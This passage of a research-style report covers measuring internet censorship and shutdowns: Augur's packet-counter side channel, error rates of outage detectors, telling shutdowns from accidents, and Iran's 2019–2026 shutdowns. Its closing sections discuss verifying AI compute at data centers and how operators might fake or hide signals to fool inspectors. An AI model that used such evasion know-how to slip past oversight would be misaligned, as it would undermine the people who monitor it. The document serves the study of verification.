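Before the filtering, France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies. Afterwards, Iran, Russia and China had the most blocked sites and France was 13th. The United States was still in the top ten, which the researchers take as a sign of remaining false positives. Comparing these rankings is a fairly weak test of the method, because it measures agreement with existing ratings of internet freedom.

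Even a genuine block page can lead observers to blame the wrong country. Russia's national block page appeared in tests of 3,695 sites through servers in Kyrgyzstan, probably because some Kyrgyz traffic passes through Russia.

Riedler and colleagues separately collected 40 official blocklists from 26 countries. Researchers could check measurements against such lists, but the lists are better for finding missed blocks than false alarms. Poland's lists of gambling and phishing sites have more than 415,000 entries, while OONI's volunteers worldwide tested about 136,000 different site names during the whole study period, so most of the Polish entries went untested. Riedler and colleagues found blocking in 163 countries, most of which publish no list.

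### Reading a stranger's packet counter

Some censors drop every packet to or from a site's address, whatever name the request contains. To detect this remotely, an observer who controls neither of two machines has to find out whether they can reach each other. *Detecting Intentional Packet Drops on the Internet via TCP/IP Side Channels* (Ensafi, Knockel and colleagues, 2013) showed how to do this. *Augur* (Pearce, Ensafi and colleagues) turned the idea into a system that could cover nearly 180 countries.

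Every IPv4 packet has an identification number between 0 and 65,535. Many machines take it from a single counter that rises by one with each packet they send to anyone. Two replies from such a machine therefore show how many packets it sent in between. Augur uses it as a "reflector" in four steps:

1. The observer sends the reflector a message accepting a connection that it never requested. The reflector sends back a rejection, which shows the counter at, say, 6.
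2. The observer sends the site a connection request with the reflector's address forged as the sender.
3. The site sends its acceptance to the reflector, which rejects it and so uses up number 7.
4. The observer contacts the reflector again and reads 8.

If a censor drops the site's packets on their way to the reflector, step 3 never happens and the second reading is 7. If the censor drops only the reflector's packets, the site doesn't receive the rejection and sends its acceptance again a little later, which produces an extra packet.

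| | First reading | Second reading | Reading after the site's retry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| The site's packets don't arrive | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Only the reflector's packets don't arrive | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Real reflectors also send packets to other machines, so a single reading proves little. Augur sends ten forged requests in one second and checks whether the counter rises faster than it did the second before. In the control seconds, when Augur sends no forged requests, nearly every reflector's counter speeds up less than half the time. After forged requests, the counters of more than 90% of reflectors speed up over 80% of the time.

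Like Trinocular, Augur repeats the trial until the evidence is strong enough, a procedure known as sequential hypothesis testing. Suppose that a reflector's counter speeds up in 40% of trials if the site's packets are blocked and in 90% if they get through. Then a trial without a speed-up is 6 times (0.6/0.1) as likely if the packets are blocked, and a trial with a speed-up is 2.25 times (0.9/0.4) as likely if they get through.

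Augur multiplies these ratios across trials. If α is the tolerated probability of a false positive and β that of a false negative, it reports blocking once the combined ratio in favor of blocking reaches

(1 − β)/α,

and rules it out once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Pearce and colleagues set both error probabilities to 10^-5, so one explanation has to fit the results about 100,000 times better than the other. In the example, seven trials in a row without a speed-up would be enough to report blocking, and 15 in a row with one would rule it out. Since real results are mixed, Augur would need about 15 trials on average if the site were blocked and about 21 if it were not.

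They limited the false-positive rate to 10^-5 because they tested about 4.1 million combinations of site and reflector. At a rate of 1%, chance alone could have produced about 41,000 false reports of blocking, compared with about 41 at 10^-5.

The test limits only random errors. Some sites use one address for servers in many places, and some firewalls discard forged requests. Either can look like censorship in every trial, so more trials would only make the wrong result look more certain. The researchers therefore repeated the test using nine of their own machines, in networks with little or no blocking, in place of the reflector. If a site failed the test there too, they attributed the failure to the site. They found 229 sites unsuitable for detecting blocks on packets from the site and 431 unsuitable for detecting blocks on packets sent to the site.

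The researchers compared Augur's results with those of an earlier study that had monitored three entry points to the anonymity network Tor. Augur correctly found two of them blocked only in China and the third blocked nowhere. But 50 of the 108 tests from Chinese reflectors were inconclusive, which shows how much the strict limit can reduce coverage. Augur also can't identify who drops the packets. Reflectors' packets were blocked most often for the website of the US National Security Agency, possibly because the site itself was rejecting them.

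Censored Planet's documentation lists Augur, Satellite and Hyperquack as its current tools. Riedler and colleagues mention only Satellite and Hyperquack in 2026, so Augur may no longer be running. The platform combined Iris with Satellite, and Quack is now part of Hyperquack, whose server lists include echo servers.

### Controls and side effects at a data center

A verifier of AI compute could use both kinds of control. To judge whether an unusual power reading comes from training, they could run a known workload on the same chips, just as Hyperquack sends a harmless name to the same server. They could also run the suspected workload at another site, just as OONI requests the same page from another network. Both require the operator's cooperation or similar hardware elsewhere. At a hidden site, the verifier wouldn't know which chips to match.

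Augur's other idea is to infer something hidden from its side effect on a third party. The reflector's owner isn't involved in the censorship, and the censor doesn't control the counter. For a data center, the local power grid might be a similar third party, because the grid's load changes with the chips' activity.

However, Augur's observer sends the forged requests, so they know exactly when the counter should speed up. They can compare those seconds with the ones before to separate the effect from the reflector's other traffic. An outsider can't start and stop a training run in someone else's data center, so they would have to look for a pattern that the run produces by itself, such as its cadence, and that is strong enough to detect from outside the building.

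## How often are the alarms wrong, and how is a shutdown told from an accident?

Nobody has a complete list of the world's internet outages, so researchers usually test one detector by comparing it with another. The resulting error rate depends on which source they treat as correct. If that source misses a real outage, a detector that found it appears to have raised a false alarm.

### One detector against another

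*Advancing the Art of Internet Edge Outage Detection* (Richter, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2018) checked Trinocular, which probes address blocks, against the server logs of a large content-delivery network. Over three months in 2017, Trinocular reported about 380,000 outages that lasted at least a full clock hour, the shortest that the hourly logs can show. The logs confirmed 27% of them. In 60% of cases, devices in the block kept contacting the company's servers as usual, and in the rest, their activity fell but not enough to count as an outage.

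On the advice of Trinocular's developers, the researchers left out unstable blocks, meaning all those with five or more outages in the three months. These made up about 3% of the blocks but more than two-thirds of the reported outages.

| Blocks included | Outages in the logs that Trinocular also found | Outages from Trinocular that the logs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 27% |
| Only those with fewer than five outages | 74% | 74% |

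Trinocular never achieved its 94% detection rate and 74% confirmation rate at the same time, although *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)* (Baltra and Heidemann, 2019) quotes them together. The filter that raised the confirmation rate from 27% to 74% also removed real outages, so the detection rate fell from 94% to 74%.

The logs are a fairly good reference because Richter and colleagues first tuned their own detector against a survey that probed every address in a sample of blocks. The detector reports an outage when the number of active addresses in a block drops below a set fraction of the previous week's minimum. At the most sensitive fraction tested, more than 60% of the reported outages conflicted with the survey. The team chose a fraction of one half, which kept the disagreement to about 3%.

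They also had data from software that some users had installed. Among about 52,000 outages that seemed to affect a whole block, they found only six in which a computer running this software was still online from an address in that block.

Guillot and colleagues tested Chocolatine, which forecasts the traffic reaching a network telescope, on 130 data series from countries, regions and networks with documented outages. It detected 90% of the outages with a false-alarm rate just under 2%. However, 90 of the series come from two incidents, in 2010 and 2011, when router bugs cut off many networks at once, so the test covers fewer kinds of outage than one might expect from 130 series.

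The result also applies only where the telescope normally sees more than 20 addresses, which is the case for about half of all countries but only 1% of separately run networks. With fewer addresses, Chocolatine did little better than guessing.

If the 2% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute interval, a single series would trigger up to six false alarms a day, and the 1,625 series that met the requirement would together trigger more than 9,000.

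### Why working blocks look dead

Many false alarms come from sparse blocks, which Baltra and Heidemann define as blocks where fewer than a fifth of the listed addresses reply to probes. Sparse blocks made up 22% of all blocks, but 85% of the blocks with ten or more outages.

Outdated availability figures make false alarms more common. Suppose half of a block's addresses used to reply, so seven unanswered probes are enough to declare the block down. If only one address in 20 replies now, seven probes in a row to a working block will go unanswered 70% of the time (0.95^7).

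Baltra and Heidemann fixed this by combining several rounds of probing. Their method accepts an outage in a sparse block only after it has tried every listed address and received no reply. With 256 addresses and at most 15 probes per round, this takes 18 rounds, or more than three hours.

Iraq's government shut down the internet on seven mornings in February 2017 to prevent cheating in exams, which provided a test of the repair. Nearly 1,000 of the country's 1,176 measured blocks went down each time. On ordinary days, 5 to 15 blocks usually appeared to be down, and the repair reduced that number by about 36%. During the shutdowns, it wrongly counted only about 12 of 880 blocks as up.

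The researchers also took 50 random blocks with reported outages, judged all 5,200 outages by hand, and found that only 446 were real. The repair removed 4,133 of the false ones and left 621, so the share of real outages rose from 9% to 42%. These blocks had about 100 reported outages each, which makes them much less stable than a typical block.

Baltra (2020) later reported in *Improving coverage of Internet outage detection* that the method had repaired about 800,000 of 900,000 sparse blocks. But sparse blocks remain common. In *Towards Improving Outage Detection with Multiple Probing Protocols*, Sethuraman, Bischof and Dainotti (2024) found that 39% of blocks had fewer than 15 addresses that replied to ordinary probes. Adding other kinds of request, such as requests for web pages, reduced the number of these blocks by 17–21%.

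False alarms also occur when a provider renumbers its customers, meaning that it moves them to different addresses. The old block of addresses then looks offline although the customers are still connected. In nearly 10% of the outages for which Richter and colleagues had data from individual computers, a computer reappeared at another address of the same provider while its old block looked offline. One small European country seemed to have by far the least reliable internet until a contact at a major provider there confirmed that the provider regularly renumbered its customers.

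Planned maintenance can cause a real but innocent loss of connection. The silences in the logs were most common from Tuesday to Thursday and typically began between 1 and 3 a.m. local time. At six of the seven largest US broadband providers, most of the affected blocks lost contact only on weekdays between midnight and 6 a.m.

Baltra and Heidemann try to recognize renumbering by counting active addresses across the whole provider. If a block goes silent but the provider's total falls by 5% or less, they assume the customers have moved to other addresses in the provider's network. They applied this rule to 23 large events at the US provider CenturyLink and classified 22 as maintenance. Only 13 of the 23 fell within the company's published maintenance windows, so the explanation for the others is unconfirmed.

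The rule can also hide a shutdown. At Iraq's largest provider, it removed 19% of the blocks' outages during the seven exam shutdowns. The researchers suspect that the shutdowns were close enough together to distort the comparison.

The one CenturyLink event that the rule left in place was a fault near the observer. More than 20,000 blocks seemed to be down for eight and a half hours when measured from Los Angeles, but only 348 seemed to be down, for two hours, when measured from the other sites.

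Comparing several vantage points solves most of these problems. Baltra and Heidemann used six sites and found that blocks appeared to be down 8.3% of the time if a failure at any one site counted as an outage, but only 0.44% if a majority of sites had to register the failure. They concluded that three independent sites are enough to filter out most local faults.

### When 99.85% accuracy gives mostly false alarms

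*Detecting Internet Outages with Precise Active Probing (extended)* (Quan, Heidemann and Pradkin, 2012) estimated that about 0.3% of the internet was unreachable at any given time. When outages are this rare, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, as in the invented example of 1,000 data centers.

*Internet Outage Detection using Passive Analysis (Poster Abstract and Poster)* (Enayet, 2022) gives a real example. It describes a forerunner of Durbin that also used traffic to the root server B-Root, and compares a week of that system's results with Trinocular's. The numbers below are in millions of seconds, added up over all blocks. Together they are equivalent to watching about 87,000 blocks for the whole week.

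| | Up according to Trinocular | Down according to Trinocular |
|---|---|---|
| Up according to B-Root traffic | 52,525.8 | 2.5 |
| Down according to B-Root traffic | 78.2 | 13.1 |

The B-Root system correctly classified 99.85% of the up-time and detected 84% of the outage time. But it reported 91.3 million seconds of outage, of which Trinocular confirmed only 13.1 million, or 14%. For an average block, the B-Root system recorded more than 17 minutes of outage in the week, compared with three minutes for Trinocular.

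The formula for precision gives the same result. Outages took up 0.030% of the time (p), the detection rate was 84.2% (d) and the false-alarm rate was 0.149% (f), so

precision = 0.842 × 0.00030 / (0.842 × 0.00030 + 0.00149 × 0.9997) ≈ 14%.

The system would have needed a false-alarm rate about one-sixth as high to reach 50% precision. If outages had occurred 0.3% of the time, the same error rates would have given it 63% precision.

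The poster gives a precision of 0.9999 as evidence that the reported outages are real. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure measures how often a block was up when the system classified it as up. A system that never reported an outage would score 0.9997 by the same measure.

Enayet repeated the comparison for dense blocks, which send a lot of traffic:

| | All blocks | Dense blocks |
|---|---|---|
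| Share of time down | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| Detection rate | 84% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.149% | 0.005% |
| Precision | 14% | 85% |

Outages were equally rare in both groups, so the improvement came almost entirely from the lower false-alarm rate. Silence from a block that normally sends a constant stream of traffic is much better evidence of an outage than silence from a quiet one. Relying only on these dense blocks reduces coverage, however, because they account for only about 15% of the observed time.

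Another test covered outages of about five minutes and used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices, as the reference. The false-alarm rate was 5.5%, far higher than in the main test, yet RIPE Atlas data confirmed 290 of the 547 reported outages (53%). Outages made up almost 8% of the events in this sample, so there were fewer non-outages per real outage that could trigger a false alarm.

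Some of the 78.2 million unconfirmed seconds may be real outages, since Trinocular is an imperfect reference. Timing errors probably explain only a small share of them. Trinocular's start and end times can be wrong by up to 330 seconds, so the two systems can disagree about part of an outage that both detected. But these errors should produce roughly equal mismatches in both directions, and the mismatch in the other direction totals only 2.5 million seconds.

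Trinocular may also have missed outages altogether, but it would have to have missed more than 80% of the real outage time to explain all 78.2 million unconfirmed seconds. In Richter and colleagues' comparison, it missed only 6% of the outages that affected whole blocks. That comparison used different blocks and longer outages, so it is not conclusive, but most of the unconfirmed time was probably false alarms.

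### When two signals can be wrong together

To limit false alarms, IODA's team requires a drop in two signals, or in one if an outside source confirms it. As an invented example of how much a second signal can help, suppose that outages affect 0.3% of intervals, and that each signal drops in 90% of those intervals and in 1% of the others.

| Evidence required | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
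|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 1% | 21% |
| Two signals that fail independently | 81% | 0.01% | 96% |
| Two signals that share a fifth of their false drops | 81% | 0.21% | 54% |

Independence matters because if a common cause makes both signals drop falsely in just 0.2% of intervals, nearly half of the confirmed alarms are false (bottom row).

One such common cause would be an error in the databases IODA uses to work out which addresses belong to which country. If a database wrongly reassigned a large range of one country's addresses to another, the first country's counts for probing and stray traffic could fall together. IODA's check of unrelated countries would not reveal the error, because their counts would not fall too. A reviewer would have to notice that the second country's counts had risen.

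Renumbering can also produce two false signs of an outage at once, because the old address block can both go silent and lose its route. Richter and colleagues found that at least some routers had lost the route to a silent block in about 16% of cases where its users were visibly still online elsewhere with the same provider, and in about 25% of cases where the users showed no sign of activity. A lost route therefore multiplies the odds of a real outage by only about 1.6, although it looks like independent confirmation.

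Outside sources can also depend on each other, so two organizations may be repeating the same original observation. According to Bischof and colleagues, some of IODA's investigations began with a news report or another organization's request for confirmation. They identified shutdowns using records from the digital-rights group Access Now, which consults internet-measurement experts as well as local partners, companies and governments.

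Strict rules also leave events out. Access Now recorded 82 national shutdowns of whole networks during the study period, and Bischof and colleagues could match only 45 of them (55%) to an outage on IODA's list. Some of the others may have affected mainly mobile networks, which IODA has trouble observing.

### Shutdown or accident?

Even a confirmed outage could be an accident. To find out how shutdowns differ from spontaneous outages, Bischof and colleagues combined IODA's outage data with Access Now's shutdown records from January 2018 to August 1, 2021. They counted 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 spontaneous outages in 150 countries. They classified an outage as a shutdown if Access Now had recorded one at the time or if they had found reports of a government order or an exam-related disruption. They classified all other outages as spontaneous, which would include any shutdowns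 that nobody reported.

For the timing comparison they used the 182 shutdowns that IODA had recorded:

| | Shutdowns | Spontaneous outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 5.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration is a multiple of 30 minutes | over 55% | 15% |
| Lasted exactly 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours | 45% | under 1% |
| Began on the hour or half hour (UTC) | 87.4% | 39.6% |
| Median time since the previous one began in the same country | 1 day | 39 days |
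| Began exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 days after the previous one | 67.7% | 0.17% |
| Visible in all three IODA signals | 94.5% | 55.3% |

The 39.6% for spontaneous outages is partly due to IODA recording data in steps of five or ten minutes, which makes many accidents appear to begin at a round time.

Shutdowns look more clearly scheduled when their start times are converted to local time. The share that began exactly on the hour rises from 47.3% to 74.2%, while the pattern for spontaneous outages hardly changes. Iran's January 2026 shutdown, for example, began at 16:30 UTC, which was 8 p.m. in Tehran. Egypt's 2011 shutdown is an exception, because routes began to disappear at 12 minutes past midnight in Cairo.

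These figures mostly reflect the habits of three governments, because Myanmar, Syria and Iraq account for 143 of the 182 shutdowns. Myanmar's military cut the connection every night at midnight for part of 2021, and Syria scheduled shutdowns around exams, starting at 2 or 4 a.m. A single policy can therefore add dozens of similar events to the data. A single shutdown lasting weeks would show few of the same patterns.

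The features also overlap, so an observer can't treat each one as independent evidence. For example, an outage that begins and ends on the hour always lasts a multiple of 30 minutes. A round starting time doesn't show who scheduled the outage, since network operators also plan maintenance for the early morning. Requiring a drop in all three signals has also become less useful, because Iran's recent shutdowns left most routes in place.

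Political events provide evidence from outside the network. Bischof and colleagues calculated the probability of a shutdown or a spontaneous outage on a given day in a given country:

| | Shutdown | Spontaneous outage |
|---|---|---|
| Election day | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| No election | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Day with a protest | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| No protest | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Day of a coup | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| No coup | 0.1% | 0.2% |

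Most elections pass without a shutdown, but if a country goes offline on election day, the probability that the outage is a shutdown rather than an accident is about 1.6/(1.6 + 0.3), or 84%, based on these figures. On a day without an election, it is about a third. Both results are rough because the published probabilities are rounded.

The team's web summary, *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages*, says that shutdowns are 286 times more likely during coups. The paper notes that the data contain only seven coups, and 28.6% of seven is two. The link is plausible, but the estimate of 286 is very imprecise with so few coups.

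The type of government is a weaker clue. On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.15 for countries in years with shutdowns, 0.28 in years with spontaneous outages and 0.47 in years with neither. Bischof and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries also tend to be poorer and invest less in their networks, which then fail more often. State ownership of the network better distinguishes shutdowns from spontaneous outages, because it was associated only with shutdowns.

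The extent of an outage can also help distinguish a shutdown from an accident. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that during Iran's shutdown in January 2026, the number of visible machines fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. An accident inside one company would not normally cause such similar drops at its competitors. A failure at a shared gateway or power grid could, so investigators still need to rule that out.

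Bischof and colleagues propose four questions to help investigators decide which outages to examine first: whether the country is an autocracy, whether an election, coup or protest was taking place, whether the outage began on the hour in local time, and whether all three signals dropped together.

### Would a training run leave similar clues?

Shutdowns can be identified largely by when officials order them. Officials choose a round hour, repeat the order the next night, and act when an election or protest threatens them. By contrast, a large training run could begin whenever the chips, data and software are ready, and may then continue for months with interruptions when hardware fails, so its exact starting time would reveal little.

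AI training also has no obvious equivalent of election day. A company might release a model months after training it, but that helps only in hindsight, and a developer could keep its model secret. A large purchase of chips could justify a closer look at the buyer, although the chips might just as well be used for inference.

The regular cadence of training is a more promising clue because it comes from how the chips work together. But it could at most show that training is under way. A permitted run and a forbidden one could have the same cadence, much as planned maintenance and a government order can both take a network offline at 2 a.m.

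CenturyLink publishes its maintenance windows, and operators of declared data centers could similarly announce large jobs in advance. A verifier could then compare each alarm with the schedule and concentrate on undeclared activity. This would remove many innocent alarms, provided that the verifier also checked whether the announced jobs were what the operator claimed. It would not help with hidden data centers, which would have no schedule.

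## What happens when a state changes how it shuts down the internet?

The clues used to tell shutdowns from accidents come from past shutdowns, so they become less useful when a government changes its methods. Iran has done so several times since 2019. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared its shutdowns of 2019, 2022 and 2026, and found that each of their three data sources would have misled an observer who relied on it alone.

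### From withdrawn routes to discarded packets

Almost all of Iran's international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). In November 2019, amid protests over fuel prices, Iran shut down the internet partly by withdrawing routes. Routers worldwide normally have routes to 80–88% of Iran's address ranges, and Iran keeps the rest in reserve or uses them only domestically. That share fell from 85.1% to 62.3% on November 20 and 54.7% a day later, as routes to about 440 ranges disappeared.

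Even then, someone watching only the routes would have noticed the shutdown late. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* dates the shutdown's start to the evening of November 16, but route coverage was still about 85% on November 17.

In September 2022, nationwide protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini in custody. Iran's government cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines connected, which limited the economic damage. These curfews added up to about 100 hours over two weeks and showed up in both IODA's routing and probing data. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no change in the routes that year, but they used snapshots from 3:30 a.m. Iranian time, outside the curfew hours, so their result says little about the curfews.

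During the war with Israel in June 2025, the routes stayed largely intact. *Iran’s Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced the disruption to a central border gateway that forged the results of name lookups, interfered with encrypted connections and let only certain protocols through. The two shutdowns of 2026 also left most routes in place:

| Shutdown | Routes | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Coverage fell from 85.1% to 54.7% | Near-complete loss |
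| September 2022 | Small dips during the curfews | Mobile networks down at night |
| June 2025 | Largely unchanged | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| January 2026 | Within a few points of 87.6% | Visible machines fell by 98% |
| February–May 2026 | Between about 85% and 87% | Visible machines fell to about 1% of normal |

*From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), an analysis of data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, gives a practical reason for leaving the routes up. When Egypt withdrew its routes in 2011, the affected networks became unreachable for everyone. If the routes stay up, the gateway can discard most packets and still let selected users through. The Iranian government may therefore have left its routes up without considering outside observers.

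In January 2026, the early loss of Iran's IPv6 routes gave routing monitors one hint of the shutdown. IPv6 normally carries less than 1% of the traffic into Iran, so few users would have noticed the loss. The monitors got no such hint before the second shutdown. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports no significant change in Iran's announced addresses when that shutdown began.

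### Three views of the same shutdowns

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used data from Censys, a company that scans the whole IPv4 internet and lists the machines that respond. They counted the Iranian machines on its list on 178 days between January and June 2026. They also used a public archive of routing tables.

For the third, they sent probes from five cities outside Iran to one fixed address in each announced range, 4,417 addresses in all. Many of these addresses have no machine that replies even in normal times, so the share of replies is a poor measure of the country's connectivity. But a sudden change in that share shows that something on the path has changed.

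The scans showed both collapses. In January, the count fell from about 935,000 machines to 19,000. In late March, it settled at 10,000 to 11,000. During 18 days of probing in April, between 96.5% and 97.4% of the ranges gave no reply, depending on the city. Such similar results over five different paths suggest a central block at Iran's border. The probes can't show how TIC discards the packets, because a firewall and a router that drops everything look the same from outside.

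The scan count lagged behind the shutdown because Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops responding. On March 1, the list still contained 3.4 million Iranian machines, but Censys had flagged 99.1% of them for removal and only 30,000 were still active. A researcher who ignored the flags would have dated the shutdown a day or two late.

Traffic into Iran had already dropped at 07:06 UTC on February 28, according to Madory's *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (2026), so even March 1 is a day late. This is largely why Cloudflare counts 88 days of shutdown while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86.

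The sources also differed on how the shutdown ended. On May 26, the date the government had announced for restoring access, the share of ranges that replied to probes jumped from about 2% to 10.5% within 18 hours. The jump was nearly identical when measured from each of the five cities. Routing coverage barely moved, from 85.9% to 86.1%. The scan count took about three weeks to level off, which alone would have suggested a gradual restoration.

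### A recovery that was mostly false

The scan count also leveled off far too high to reflect the size of Iran's internet. After each of the two shutdowns, Censys listed about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as in early January. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports from Cloudflare's data that web traffic from Iran settled at about 59% of its pre-shutdown level.

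Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka first used Turkey as a control. If Censys had started scanning more thoroughly everywhere, the Turkish count should have jumped as Iran's did. It rose only from 1.30 million on February 26 to 1.53 million on June 15.

They then checked where the additional Iranian machines were:

| | January 5 | February 26 | June 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible machines | 938,000 | 3.48 million | 3.34 million |
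| Address blocks with visible machines | 17,563 | 20,692 | 20,414 |
| Separately run networks | 554 | 580 | 543 |
| Visible machines per block | 53 | 168 | 164 |

By June the number of blocks had risen by only 16%, while the number of machines per block had tripled. The University of Tehran went from 55 visible machines to about 21,000. If new networks had come online, the number of blocks should have grown along with the number of machines.

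The replies were also suspicious. About 89% of the listed machines responded on port 5353, which devices such as printers use to find each other on a local network, and all of these replies were empty. In early January, the share was 6.7%. The number of web servers and other services that gave meaningful replies stayed roughly the same.

Finally, the researchers sent the standard port 5353 query to all 256 addresses in 20 affected blocks. About 93% of the addresses replied to four of the five probing sites, and 67% replied to the fifth, in New York, where some queries got lost. Only about 2% of the same addresses ran a web server.

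Replies even came from the first and last addresses of blocks, which networks normally reserve for other purposes and don't assign to machines. Of the 39 reserved addresses tested, 31 to 37 replied to each site. All the replies were byte-for-byte identical, and queries for a random name that didn't exist got no reply. The researchers concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was recognizing the standard query and answering it on behalf of addresses with no machine behind them.

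The study doesn't explain why the equipment does this. Its measurements don't show that anyone meant to deceive observers, since an accidental side effect of filtering equipment could look the same from outside.

The false replies also made internet access appear to recover in the middle of the second shutdown. Between April 6 and May 19, the scan count rose from 11,000 to 73,000. But in the university networks that drove the increase, about 26,500 addresses gave the empty reply and only a few dozen ran a real web or mail service. The share of ranges that replied to probes stayed at about 2%. The increase could be mistaken for a real recovery because the government was giving more approved users access at the time, and Madory had seen traffic into Iran slowly growing.

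Access probably widened a little, but that explains almost none of the rise in the scan count. An observer who compared only traffic and scans would have seen both rise and thought the larger increase confirmed the smaller one.

### Survivors that were never behind the gateway

Some machines stayed visible throughout the deepest part of the shutdown. Some of these had never depended on Iran's gateway, so an observer could wrongly assume that the government had exempted them.

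Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found these using routing announcements, which list the networks a packet would cross to reach its destination. For each apparent survivor, they calculated the share of observed paths that passed through Iran's gateways. Five networks known to depend on TIC served as controls, and nearly all of their paths passed through Iran, as expected.

| Operator | Machines visible on at least 12 of 14 days | Paths through Iran |
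|---|---|---|
| MCCI (mobile operator) | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran (hosting) | 1,228 | 100% |
| ArvanCloud (content delivery) | 1,024 | 2% |
| SabaIdea (video sites) | 779 | 77% |
| SGHL1 | 512 | 0% |

ArvanCloud stayed reachable because servers outside Iran handled nearly all its traffic. SGHL1 and three other networks had not used Iranian routes even before the shutdown, although location databases listed their addresses as Iranian. Across all the operators for which the study gives counts, 1,650 of 7,151 persistent machines (23%) belonged to networks that almost entirely bypassed Iran's gateways.

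Five of SabaIdea's 15 address ranges could be reached through a British delivery network and stayed online, while the other ten depended on TIC. Among all the address ranges that stayed online, those that really were behind the gateway mostly belonged to infrastructure, such as the mobile network's core equipment and the state backbone, rather than to ordinary users.

IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, found that state infrastructure, universities and some cloud providers remained reachable during the shutdown. It noted that Iran's system of selective access was supposed to keep these same groups online. However, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found no visible machines at the University of Tehran or Sharif University on at least 12 of the 14 days. The match is therefore good evidence of exemptions only if the count excludes both empty replies and addresses that bypass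 the gateway.

### Smaller and more selective restrictions

Local shutdowns are much easier to overlook than nationwide ones, which are hard to miss even if some signals are misleading. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) classifies 55.8% of recorded shutdowns as regional. A small area may contain too few measured machines for a reliable result, and observers often can't tell where a mobile user is. Large online platforms could see many local shutdowns in their own usage data, but they typically publish only national figures or none.

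Iran restricted access locally before its nationwide shutdown in January 2026. From December 29, users in parts of Tehran and several other cities reported slow or failed connections, sometimes only in the area around a single cell tower. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* later found possible traces of these restrictions in Cloudflare's data. By January 4, traffic that probably came from people had fallen to about 35% of its reference maximum, while the share from bots had grown, probably because people give up on a bad connection and automated programs keep trying. A public holiday on January 2 complicates the comparison.

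Governments can make their interference harder to detect by throttling a service, which means slowing it down until people stop using it. A simple reachability test still succeeds when the connection is slow. OONI has developed a separate test for throttling and used it in Kazakhstan, Russia and Türkiye.

Governments can also switch from one kind of restriction to another. On January 13, 2026, two days before the presidential election, Uganda's regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access. National traffic stayed near zero until a partial restoration on January 17, according to Cloudflare. OONI reports that WhatsApp and Facebook were also blocked after the election. An outage detector could therefore show a recovery while people still lacked the services they used most.

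Iran has gone further by introducing allowlists, which block everything except approved users or services. After the January shutdown, traffic returned to only about a quarter of its former level. A pilot program at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce gave businesses international access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. During the second shutdown, mobile operators sold unfiltered access to selected customers as "Internet Pro." ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes how approved accounts kept posting on X while most Iranians were offline, so posts from Iran did not show that the public had access.

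IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) used differences between its signals to work out who was connected to what. Responses to probes stayed at about 3%, so most of the country was still cut off from the global internet. Use of Google Search recovered, but Iranians could reach it through the domestic network. Google Maps was not available on that network, so a slight rise in its use suggested that some people had global access again. Stray traffic also rose slightly at Irancell, a mobile operator that took part in Internet Pro, which supported the same conclusion, though neither rise would have been convincing alone.

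Preparations for a shutdown may also be visible. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) describes censorship tests that happened to be running from a server inside Iran in June 2025. The researchers tried 9,000 site names with each of several protocols. With QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, one name failed in the first round and all 9,000 shortly before the shutdown. With name lookups over TCP, the more reliable of the internet's two main ways of carrying data, failures rose from 15% to 97%.

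The researchers suggest that observers could use such changes to predict shutdowns. But their evidence comes from one server and one shutdown, when war was already disrupting the network. To estimate how often such a warning would be false, researchers would need to know how often similar blocks occur without a shutdown following.

Even a large shutdown can be hard to tell apart from a large accidental outage. When Tanzania's government shut down the internet during the October 2025 election, Cloudflare recorded a traffic drop of more than 90% that lasted about 26 hours. A power failure there in June 2026 left a nearly identical pattern, according to Ohlsen. In Cameroon in 2025, providers blamed an outage on a technical fault at a cable landing station, while activists suspected a shutdown in response to protests.

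Satellite internet could make this problem worse. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian deputy minister said that month that if Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut the electricity to keep people offline in a crisis. Observers abroad could easily mistake such a shutdown for a power failure.

### Signals that a data center operator could control

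Iran kept its routing signal normal with almost no effort. A verifier of AI compute should ask whether an operator could keep each signal normal while doing forbidden work. Written records and job schedules are easy to keep normal. Electricity use is harder because the chips can't run without power, although an operator might try to disguise the pattern of use.

Operators could also fake signals. Researchers noticed the false machines in Iran when they sent queries whose correct results they already knew. Similarly, inspectors could request data from a rack of chips they knew was switched off. If the data showed normal activity, it would be false. But this test might catch only careless operators. No one has shown that the Iranian gateway was designed to fool researchers, and an operator who wanted to fool inspectors would prepare for such tests.

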